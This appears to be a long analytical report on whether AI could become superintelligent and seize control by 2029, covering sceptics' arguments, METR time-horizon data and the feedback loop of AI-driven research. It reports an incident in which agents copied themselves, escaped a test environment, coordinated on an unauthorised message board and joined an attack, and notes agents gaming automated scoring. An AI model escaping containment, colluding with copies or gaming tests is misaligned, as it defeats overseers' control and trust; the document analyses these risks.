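One reason is that the term covers very different things. At one extreme, an AI system suggests thousands of small changes to a model, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work, as older software has done for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of all the hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide. A company could truthfully announce that it had achieved the first, and the public could think it meant the second.

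Narayanan also denies that self-improvement leads automatically to superintelligence. New medicines need clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years, however intelligent the drug's designer is. No intelligence could forecast the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in the initial measurements grow until they make the forecast useless. These examples show that superintelligence would have limits, but taking over a power grid requires neither a clinical trial nor a perfect weather forecast. The limits that matter here are in hacking, persuasion and physical work.

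By September, Narayanan had described more precisely what would worry him. In a note on Anthropic's data about its own automation, he argued that people would stay in control even if AI did every task that someone could clearly specify, because they would still do the work between tasks. They could lose that control under "full" recursive self-improvement, with no people in the loop. He thinks regulators should target such closed loops rather than the amount of computing power a company uses.

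Recent evidence comes closer to meeting Narayanan's condition but doesn't meet it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI assistance caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though people still run the process there. Even if the normal-technology view is right in 2026, it may not hold in 2029, and Narayanan doesn't guarantee that it will.

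### Kaplan: science fiction and a failed test

Jerry Kaplan earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, co-founded several technology companies and now teaches at Stanford. He has suggested that something like human-level general intelligence may already exist, but in an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he called the fear that AI will rise up and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". He told Mounk that he couldn't rule out that outcome categorically, but would rank it with the risk of aliens landing tomorrow. He called it a "made-up risk" that people believe in mainly because films and books have prepared them to.

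Kaplan's best evidence is the way people described the Hugging Face break-in. Headlines suggested that a thousand rogue agents had joined forces and escaped. By his account, OpenAI deliberately switched off a model's safety controls to see what it could do, which he considers reasonable. One program then started about a thousand copies of itself and gave each a problem from the test, because running them in parallel was faster. The test environment failed to contain them. Kaplan blames incompetence and negligence, and thinks talk of rogue AI lets the responsible people off too lightly. He compares the models to a toy that is a choking hazard, which is dangerous without intending to harm the child.

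The L.A. Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because each relies on critical assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues studied nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate, and found that an attacker would face major constraints in using any of them to cause extinction, though they couldn't rule it out. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* adds that the industry benefits from such predictions because they make its technology seem impressive. Many of the people now warning of the danger believed in it long before AI could do much, so recent events can't be what first convinced them.

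These arguments are a good reason to distrust the most dramatic accounts of the incidents, but a weaker reason to think a takeover won't happen. Submarines appeared in fiction before navies had useful ones, so the origin of an idea is little evidence of whether it is true. Vermeer's work concerns extinction, and AI systems could take control without killing everyone. If a takeover did happen, investigators would probably find negligence and a badly designed safeguard behind it too, as they do after most industrial disasters.

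Kaplan told Mounk that the idea of the agents collaborating in the break-in was ridiculous. But his account leaves out METR's finding, reported by Shin in *AI doomsday fears are real, but panic isn’t the answer*, that the agents had discovered one another on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, and about 700 took part in the attack. Kaplan is right that they were copies of one program, but copies with the same training may find it easier to cooperate than a thousand strangers would, and a takeover by a swarm depends on cooperation.

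### Where the sceptics disagree with one another

| | Erdil | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kaplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI outdo people at everything? | Even odds of full automation by 2040 | People using AI can stay ahead of AI alone | General intelligence may already exist |
| Main reason for doubt | Chips and data limit a software explosion | Organisations adapt slowly, and people can limit AI's power | AI has no goals of its own |
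| How to treat the risk of takeover | Society needs a plan now | Research it, and strengthen defences that help anyway | Concentrate on real product dangers |

Some of these positions contradict each other. Erdil discussed with Kokotajlo how people would fare among AI systems that far outnumber and outthink them, but Narayanan and Kapoor say AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people working with AI. If Erdil's forecast is right, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for lasting human control could fail around 2040. Kaplan's comparison with an alien landing makes sense only if the danger is remote, which conflicts with Erdil's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of a software explosion within three years.

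The claim about 2029 needs all four links to hold, so it can be wrong even if the sceptics disagree about which one fails. Erdil mainly doubts that superintelligence will arrive in time. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly doubt that AI could seize and hold power if people built sensible defences. Kaplan doubts that AI would try. Their views don't amount to expert agreement on one conclusion, because each accepts something that another denies.

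### The cruxes

Seven questions account for most of the distance between these sceptics and people such as Christiano and Kokotajlo:

1. Can AI keep speeding up AI research on roughly the same chips? This matters most for the 2029 deadline. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not, and Erdil doesn't. Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the feedback loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.
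2. Is AI research like mathematics? Patel argues that it is, because both reward great persistence in collecting easy gains, and AI went from failing at simple sums in 2023 to solving one of mathematics' most famous open problems in 88 hours (*Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes him at length). In July, Narayanan thought AI was nowhere near great feats of scientific creativity. The autumn's mathematics counts against that, though a proof is easier to check than a research direction.
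3. How far can thinking replace experience? The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that later models will at some point pass people in the same ordinary sense. Both could be right, in which case the question is how much experimenting a takeover requires.
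4. Does AI have to wait for people to give it control? If so, slow adoption protects infrastructure for decades. If AI systems can break in, it protects much less.
5. Can people using AI keep up with AI acting alone? Narayanan and Kapoor's defences rely on this. Christiano expects AI systems so much faster and more numerous than people that human help would add little.
6. Do the 2026 incidents reveal what AI systems will pursue, or only how badly companies ran their tests? Christiano sees an early form of the motive for takeover in the Hugging Face break-in. Kaplan sees a program following instructions in a leaky container.
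7. How would AI systems that could take control treat people? Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about this, and about how much comfort to take from the fact that most of today's models seem fairly nice.

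## Whether measured progress points to superhuman systems by 2029

The first of the four links, arrival, depends on how fast AI is improving, and researchers have more data on that than on anything else in the dispute. Much of the argument is about a chart from METR, the nonprofit whose researchers went through Anthropic's private data. It plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date, and the time horizons have risen exponentially since 2019. It is hard to say whether the trend will hold until 2029, and what a system with the time horizon it predicts for that year could do.

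### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR begins with tasks whose answers a program can check, such as writing a particular function or training a small AI model to sort data. Most come from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR then pays skilled professionals, averaging about five years' experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. About four people usually attempt each task. METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow person can't distort much. In the original 2025 study, people failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

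Next, METR has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. If p is the agent's chance of success and t is the task's length for a person, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here α reflects how capable the agent is, and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, the figure that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was responding to in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to the author and investor Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1 and a 50% chance means even odds, so making a task four times longer cut the odds by a factor of four, or by half for each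 doubling. If the same pattern held for longer tasks, Mythos would have a one-in-three chance of completing a 32-hour task and less than a 1% chance of completing a 2,000-hour one.

A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 16 hours, not to how long the AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the odds on a particular 16-hour task may be higher or lower. On tasks of roughly two hours, which was about GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

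### The latest figures

For most of 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. On that set, METR estimates that time horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019. The confidence interval of 162 to 223 days comes from an earlier set of 170 tasks that gave the same central estimate. The doubling time is shorter for recent models, at 131 days for those released since 2023, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

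In March 2023, GPT-4 could do tasks that took a programmer four minutes. By August 2025, GPT-5 could do tasks that took three hours. By February 2026, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

METR's newest update, published on 20 November 2026, adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 110 days.

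### Extending the line to a work-year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. Starting from the 40 hours reported in November, it takes about 5.6 doublings. The table shows when the horizon would reach a work-year at each pace, and how long it would be at the end of 2029.

| Doubling time | Work-year, counting from 16 hours in April 2026 | Work-year, counting from 40 hours in November 2026 | Horizon at the end of 2029, counting from 40 hours |
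|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (since 2019) | January 2030 | December 2029 | 1 work-year |
| 131 days (since 2023) | October 2028 | November 2028 | 8 work-years |
| 110 days (November update) | May 2028 | August 2028 | 26 work-years |
| 89 days (since 2024) | December 2027 | April 2028 | 140 work-years |

Counting from November, the confidence intervals give a range of July 2028 to May 2029 for the trend since 2023, and May 2029 to May 2030 for the trend since 2019.

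Almost every version reaches a work-year horizon before or very close to the end of 2029. The fastest and slowest trends reach it less than two years apart, but their horizons at the end of 2029, shown in the last column, differ by a factor of more than a hundred. The trend is therefore a fair guide to when AI will reach a milestone a few doublings away, but it is poor at predicting how capable AI will be by the end of 2029.

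Errors in the estimate of today's horizon affect the forecast less than errors in the estimated pace. If the true horizon in November was 17 hours rather than 40, it would reach a work-year only about four months later at the newest pace. Requiring 80% success rather than 50% would take about two more doublings if the gap between the two horizons stays as it was for Mythos, a delay of seven months at the newest pace and thirteen at the slowest.

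The rise from 16 hours in April to 40 in November is weak evidence of a slowdown. It is only 1.3 doublings in seven months, which looks slower than any recent trend, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the 16-hour figure was at the very edge of what the old set could measure.

### Why a work-year horizon is not superintelligence

A superintelligence would have to beat the best humans by a wide margin, but METR compares AI with competent professionals who are new to the project, whom it likens to new hires or freelance contractors. Someone who already knew the code might finish far sooner. An AI with a work-year horizon would match these professionals on half of the projects that take them a year, which is impressive but isn't the same as outdoing the best engineers.

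The tasks METR measures are also narrow. Rewriting a utility's billing software might count as a year-long task on its scale, but persuading a fuel supplier to keep delivering during a crisis would not, because no program could score it. A year of human work also doesn't usually follow one precise set of instructions, because people spend part of the year finding out what the job is, and the instructions change when a colleague leaves or a customer complains.

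A system could also become superhuman without its horizon showing it. The method needs a human completion time for each task, or at least an estimate of one, so it can't assign a length to a problem that no human has ever solved. A system's horizon also doesn't rise when it solves an ordinary problem exceptionally well.

Such a system would fall short of the definition, but thousands of fast copies, each able to finish half the year-long software projects it attempted, could still do a great deal where failures do little harm. They are therefore relevant to the route to takeover that relies on many human-level systems.

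### Weaknesses in the measurements

An extrapolation depends most on the longest tasks, for which there is the least evidence. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of those. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that the estimate was very noisy, Lee reports. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks were unreliable. The November update has longer tasks, but most of the times given for how long they take people are estimates.

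Better timings would be very expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. At the same rates, 50 tasks of a work-year each would take 200,000 hours and cost more than $60 million. The work would also take a year, during which AI horizons would grow about tenfold at the current pace. Nobody is therefore likely to confirm a work-year horizon the way METR confirmed a one-hour horizon.

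In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human task times, including those that were guessed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis did not test whether METR happened to give harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

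In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) question a statistical assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When they estimated the relationship from the data instead, they found that difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model whose time horizon went from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon went from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They don't dispute the exponential growth in time horizons.

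This could mean that the fast trend since 2023 is partly an illusion, because it starts with GPT-4, which was in the flat stretch. But OpenAI's o3, which was well past the flat stretch, had a horizon of about two hours in April 2025, and Mythos had one of about 16 hours a year later. That is three doublings of about 120 days each. If the Mythos figure is roughly right, the fast pace continued where doublings were harder to achieve.

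Agents sometimes pass an automatic test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to find such runs, has several people review the suspicious ones, and corrects the scores. Even when agents don't cheat, passing the tests can overstate the quality of their work. METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when reviewers judge the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests. For example, the maintainers of a software project might refuse code that passes every test because it is badly documented or will be hard to change later.

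In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points out that METR's tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely limit resources, and seldom punish mistakes. He also thinks the human sample was too small and too closely connected to METR. He concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace human workers. That goes too far, since the same tests have separated weak models from strong ones for years. His point about mistakes does matter for infrastructure, because an agent can try again after failing at most of METR's tasks but may not get a second attempt after opening the wrong breaker.

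METR has found similar trends outside software, though the time horizons themselves are much longer or shorter depending on the field. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If the horizon for some kind of work is a hundred times shorter than for software, that work is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years at the most recent doubling rate.

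### Broader measures of progress

Epoch AI compiles the Epoch Capabilities Index, which reduces the dependence on any one set of tasks by combining many benchmarks into a single score. It uses the statistical method that lets examiners compare students who took different tests. A model earns a higher score by solving problems that other models tend to fail. The scale has no natural unit, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores, whereas a programmer can readily interpret a time horizon of four hours. Naam notes that, as a rule of thumb, a gain of about five points has corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon.

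The index and several other measures have been used to ask whether progress is speeding up. *Epoch AI's Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI cautions that the speedup may not extend to work that is harder to check. Anthropic has its own version of the index, and its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

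That acceleration may be smaller than it looks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that Anthropic's index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. METR's public horizon trend has sped up much less, with a doubling time of 110 days in the November update compared with 131 days for the trend since 2023.

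Any such comparison assumes that the scale measures amounts of ability, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, doubts that benchmarks do. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better. A small increase in score could reflect a huge gain in ability, or the reverse. On that view, a straight line on the chart doesn't guarantee steady progress in the abilities that matter for controlling a power grid.

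The Center for AI Safety's freelance-work benchmark is closer to ordinary employment. Christiano cited a rise in its success rate from under 2% to about 40% in a year, which means the odds of success grew more than thirtyfold. At the pace of progress METR currently measures, the odds would have grown only about tenfold, assuming longer jobs reduce them as steeply as they did for Mythos.

The rise in the success rate is some of the best evidence that recent gains extend beyond METR's narrow set of tasks. But a rate of 40% at ten-hour jobs is less impressive, because a client who hired AI for all of these jobs would still have to redo most of them. That rate implies a 50% horizon of somewhat less than ten hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

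### What the mathematics results show

In autumn 2026, AI surpassed the best humans on some math problems. Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. They had a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that this version ran to 17.4 million lines and that Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000. More proofs followed quickly, including some from Google.

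Time horizons can't measure this because they depend on how long a task takes humans, and mathematicians had worked on the problem for more than 150 years without finishing it. On this evidence, AI already meets part of the definition of superintelligence in one field. The evidence is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can only recombine what humans already know.

The results also show how much a reliable checker helps. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. After 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. A proof checker can pick out any valid proof with little effort. Without one, someone has to choose among 500 plausible arguments, nearly all of them wrong. A computer could also check 17.4 million lines of proof, which nobody could have read with much confidence.

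Checkable answers help in training because developers can automatically reward a model each time it gets a proof or a program right, millions of times over. Rewarding good choices of research direction is much harder, because the results may take a year to arrive and people may still disagree about them.

The tasks involved in a takeover differ in this way. An intruder usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, but nobody can check in an afternoon whether a repair plan will keep a grid stable through next winter. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore better evidence about hacking than about running infrastructure.

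### Where models remain weak

METR's November update tested judgement directly. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Models are improving even at designing evaluations. Faisal reported that METR had rated every model's designs "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". There are too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend, and METR's Matt Putz said they are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The lack of a steep measured trend therefore doesn't show that progress is slow.

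In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models that score highest on its capabilities index.

In July, METR tested open-ended research by having six older models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem on which volunteers compete. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and people could get the same improvement for less money except when the budget was small (The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*). Easy gains were scarce because the starting point already included dozens of human improvements.

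The most pessimistic estimates of AI progress are based on data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. From these data, Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times higher. Naam also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predicted.

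Starting from 16 minutes changes the forecast a lot, because a work-year is 7,500 times longer, or almost 13 doublings. The 80% horizon would reach a work-year in autumn 2030 at the newest pace and in autumn 2033 at the pace since 2019. If real-world horizons are growing more slowly than benchmark horizons, both dates are too early.

Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured. METR's times come from people new to the project, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI engineer 16 minutes might take METR's contractor more than two hours. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference would shrink the gap at OpenAI from a factor of 33 to about three. But a year of the expert's work would then contain far more than a year of the contractor's, so the milestone would be harder to reach.

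### How far the trend can be projected

The trend has lasted long enough to deserve some trust. GPT-2's horizon in 2019 was about two seconds, so reaching a work week took about 16 doublings in less than eight years. Reaching a work-year would take about six more. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity, and it sees no sign yet of levelling off. This is only weak evidence that the trend will continue, because growth towards a ceiling also looks exponential at first, and small differences in early data imply very different ceilings.

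At least one forecast of a slowdown has not come true so far, though it has another year to run. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attributed the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for getting tasks right. It predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizable share of computing power and could no longer expand so quickly. Tenfold growth a year means one doubling every 110 days, which is still the pace in METR's November update.

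METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data at Anthropic over the next year, though it said it wasn't confident of this. Extrapolating further means assuming that whatever has driven progress will continue at the same rate. AI could speed up its own development, or chips and money could run short, and the chart doesn't show which will happen first.

The measured trend makes it likely that by the end of 2029 AI will succeed at least half the time on well-specified software projects that would take a person a year. It also makes superhuman performance likely in more fields where a computer can check the answer. It doesn't show that AI will be superintelligent by then, because superintelligence would require similar gains in judgement, in work with other people and in tasks that allow few mistakes. The freelance results suggest some of those gains are coming quickly, while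 the companies' own data suggest the gains lag well behind.

If models began to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees, or if METR started using evaluations that AI had designed, that would be better evidence of whether superhuman systems will arrive by 2029 than another doubling on METR's chart, which would do little to settle the question. If neither has happened by the end of 2027, arrival by 2029 will look much less likely.

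## Whether AI research can speed itself up

The leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, according to a joint statement reprinted by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement also describes the effect on the pace of progress as hard to predict. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about that effect, since a company could automate all its research and still find each advance harder than the last.

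### The feedback loop and its threshold

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. Staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could edit whole files. Agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, dated only "20XX", agents build and train their own successors.

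From then on the loop would work through software efficiency, the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. If efficiency doubles, the same data centre can run twice as many AI researchers of a given ability, or fewer but better ones. Those researchers find further improvements, which let the data centre run still more researchers. But easy discoveries tend to come first, so each doubling takes more research than the one before.

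Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, ask whether the growing number of AI researchers can outrun these diminishing returns. A simple version of the argument needs only one number, r. If R is the total research to date and S is software efficiency, then in suitable units

S = R^r

so each doubling of research yields r doublings of efficiency. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the amount of research per month is proportional to S. Progress then speeds up if r > 1, and slows down if r < 1.

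Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. With r = 1.5, the second doubling needs 59% more research than the first, but twice as many researchers are working on it, so it takes 9.5 months. With r = 0.75, the second doubling needs two and a half times as much research as the first, so it takes 15 months even with twice as many researchers.

| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fifth | Ten doublings in all (about 1,000-fold) |
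|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 4.8 months | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.75 | 12 months | 15 months | 19 months | 30 months | 35 years |

For a deadline of 2029, the starting speed matters about as much as r. If automation made the first doubling take three months instead of twelve, every time in the table would be a quarter as long. Even with r = 0.75, AI would then get five doublings, a 32-fold gain, in about two years. A large burst of progress is therefore still possible when r is below 1, even though runaway progress is not.

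In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden separately model the initial speed-up and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They assume that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software, which includes data and fine-tuning as well as algorithms. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast as it does now to keep overall progress at its present pace.

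Nobody knows r well. Eth and Davidson looked at how quickly past research effort had improved AI algorithms, and concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies an even lower r. r is hard to estimate partly because companies hired more researchers, bought more chips and collected better data at the same time. An analyst who credits the researchers with most of the resulting progress will get a higher r than one who credits the chips. The two Forethought papers draw heavily on the same earlier estimates, so they shouldn't count as two independent results.

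### How much faster AI makes researchers

The most careful experiment on this found that programmers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025). In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. Each supplied a list of real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, according to IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*.

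When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, the design began to fail. A randomised trial needs people who are willing to work without AI, and fewer people are willing as AI becomes more useful. METR (2026) reported that the study was missing the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably some of the most enthusiastic users. The main reason was that developers expected more from AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The trial therefore probably underestimated the benefit of AI.

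Surveys avoid that problem but rely on people to judge their own speed. METR (2026) asked users of AI tools separately about the speed of their work and its value to their team. They reported working about three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. This gap could arise if people use AI for extra tasks, such as making an optional chart, that it does quickly but they would otherwise have skipped.

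Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. Their estimate of how much AI multiplied their productivity rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. By October 2026, users of the company's most capable internal model put it at about 12x on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. A few very high answers also pulled up the average in a survey from the time of Opus 4.5, where the mean was over 3x but the median was 2x, according to a post by the LessWrong user wunan.

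Some of this is surely exaggeration, but probably not all of it. The programmers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's 12x by 1.5 still leaves 8x, although people might exaggerate more when the tool is more impressive. Individuals can also gain a lot while the company gains much less. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the researcher becomes only 1.85 times faster overall.

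Outsiders gave lower figures. *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, estimated a speed-up of about 1.6x in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4x at the start of the year.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Based on this figure, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) argued that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, if the code was of similar quality.

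Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. If every result needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could at most have doubled the code they merged. An eightfold rise means extra code must be replacing some of the other work, for instance by letting researchers test an idea instead of arguing about it. If output is the square root of the product of code and other work, eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives 2.8 times the output.

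Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. The weak point is the assumption that the code is equally useful. One reader of Kwa's note described testing product ideas faster and more cheaply but finding good ones only about as often as before.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Individual productivity matters only if it makes the models improve faster. METR measured that more directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 and based on work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October.

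METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers. It also saw records of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, staff numbers, code output and spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. It interviewed about 15 key staff, according to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant data and kept particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews.

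METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

Outsiders can't see all of this acceleration. METR's figure of 1.9x on Anthropic's capability index is higher than the 1.7x in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card because it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. That argument is hard to defend once the internal models are included, but outsiders can't test them.

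METR's researchers had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns and the need for more computing power should make it hard to achieve. After seeing the internal data, most of those on the project came to believe that the pace had roughly doubled, though they still disagreed among themselves. Their change of view gives the estimate some credibility, as does the fact that METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates.

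In an August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR reviewed both the public and private versions of the report and said the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

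The public cannot check most of this. METR wrote a report of about 100 pages, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say that they depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster (full statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic is also about to sell shares to the public and stands to gain from a reputation for speed.

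If the pace went from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, as METR estimates, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without AI. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI attributed the earlier industry-wide acceleration it found to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that method, so its effects are not evidence of a feedback loop.

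Even if METR is right about everything, Anthropic has not yet tested the theory of a software intelligence explosion, which assumes a fixed stock of chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but compute was still growing. People also still run the research, and by McCandlish's account, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

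The work left to people limits the total gain. If AI did 90% of the research ten times faster and people did the rest at their old speed, research overall would go about 5 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, research would go only 10 times faster. Automating the last 10% would remove this limit, so the final steps of automation, which are also likely to be the hardest, could matter more than all the earlier ones.

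### Whether chips would stop the loop

Erdil's main objection is that AI researchers with a fixed number of chips would soon run out of experiments. The model above ignores this because it counts only researchers. Suppose instead that doubling the number of researchers, with no more experiments, multiplies research output by 2^α, where α is between 0 and 1. The condition for acceleration becomes

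α × r > 1

With α = 0.5 and r = 1.5, the product is 0.75, which is below the threshold. The loop that accelerated in the table would now slow down, with each doubling taking about 12% longer than the one before.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as for models. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as software efficiency rises, the same chips can run more experiments as the number of researchers grows. In that case α drops out and the threshold returns to r > 1. AI researchers might also waste fewer experiments by designing them better and stopping the bad ones early.

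This reply works best for small experiments. A trick that helps a small model sometimes fails on a large one, so companies have to test important changes near full size. They also tend to use efficiency gains to train bigger models. The true threshold therefore probably lies between the two formulas.

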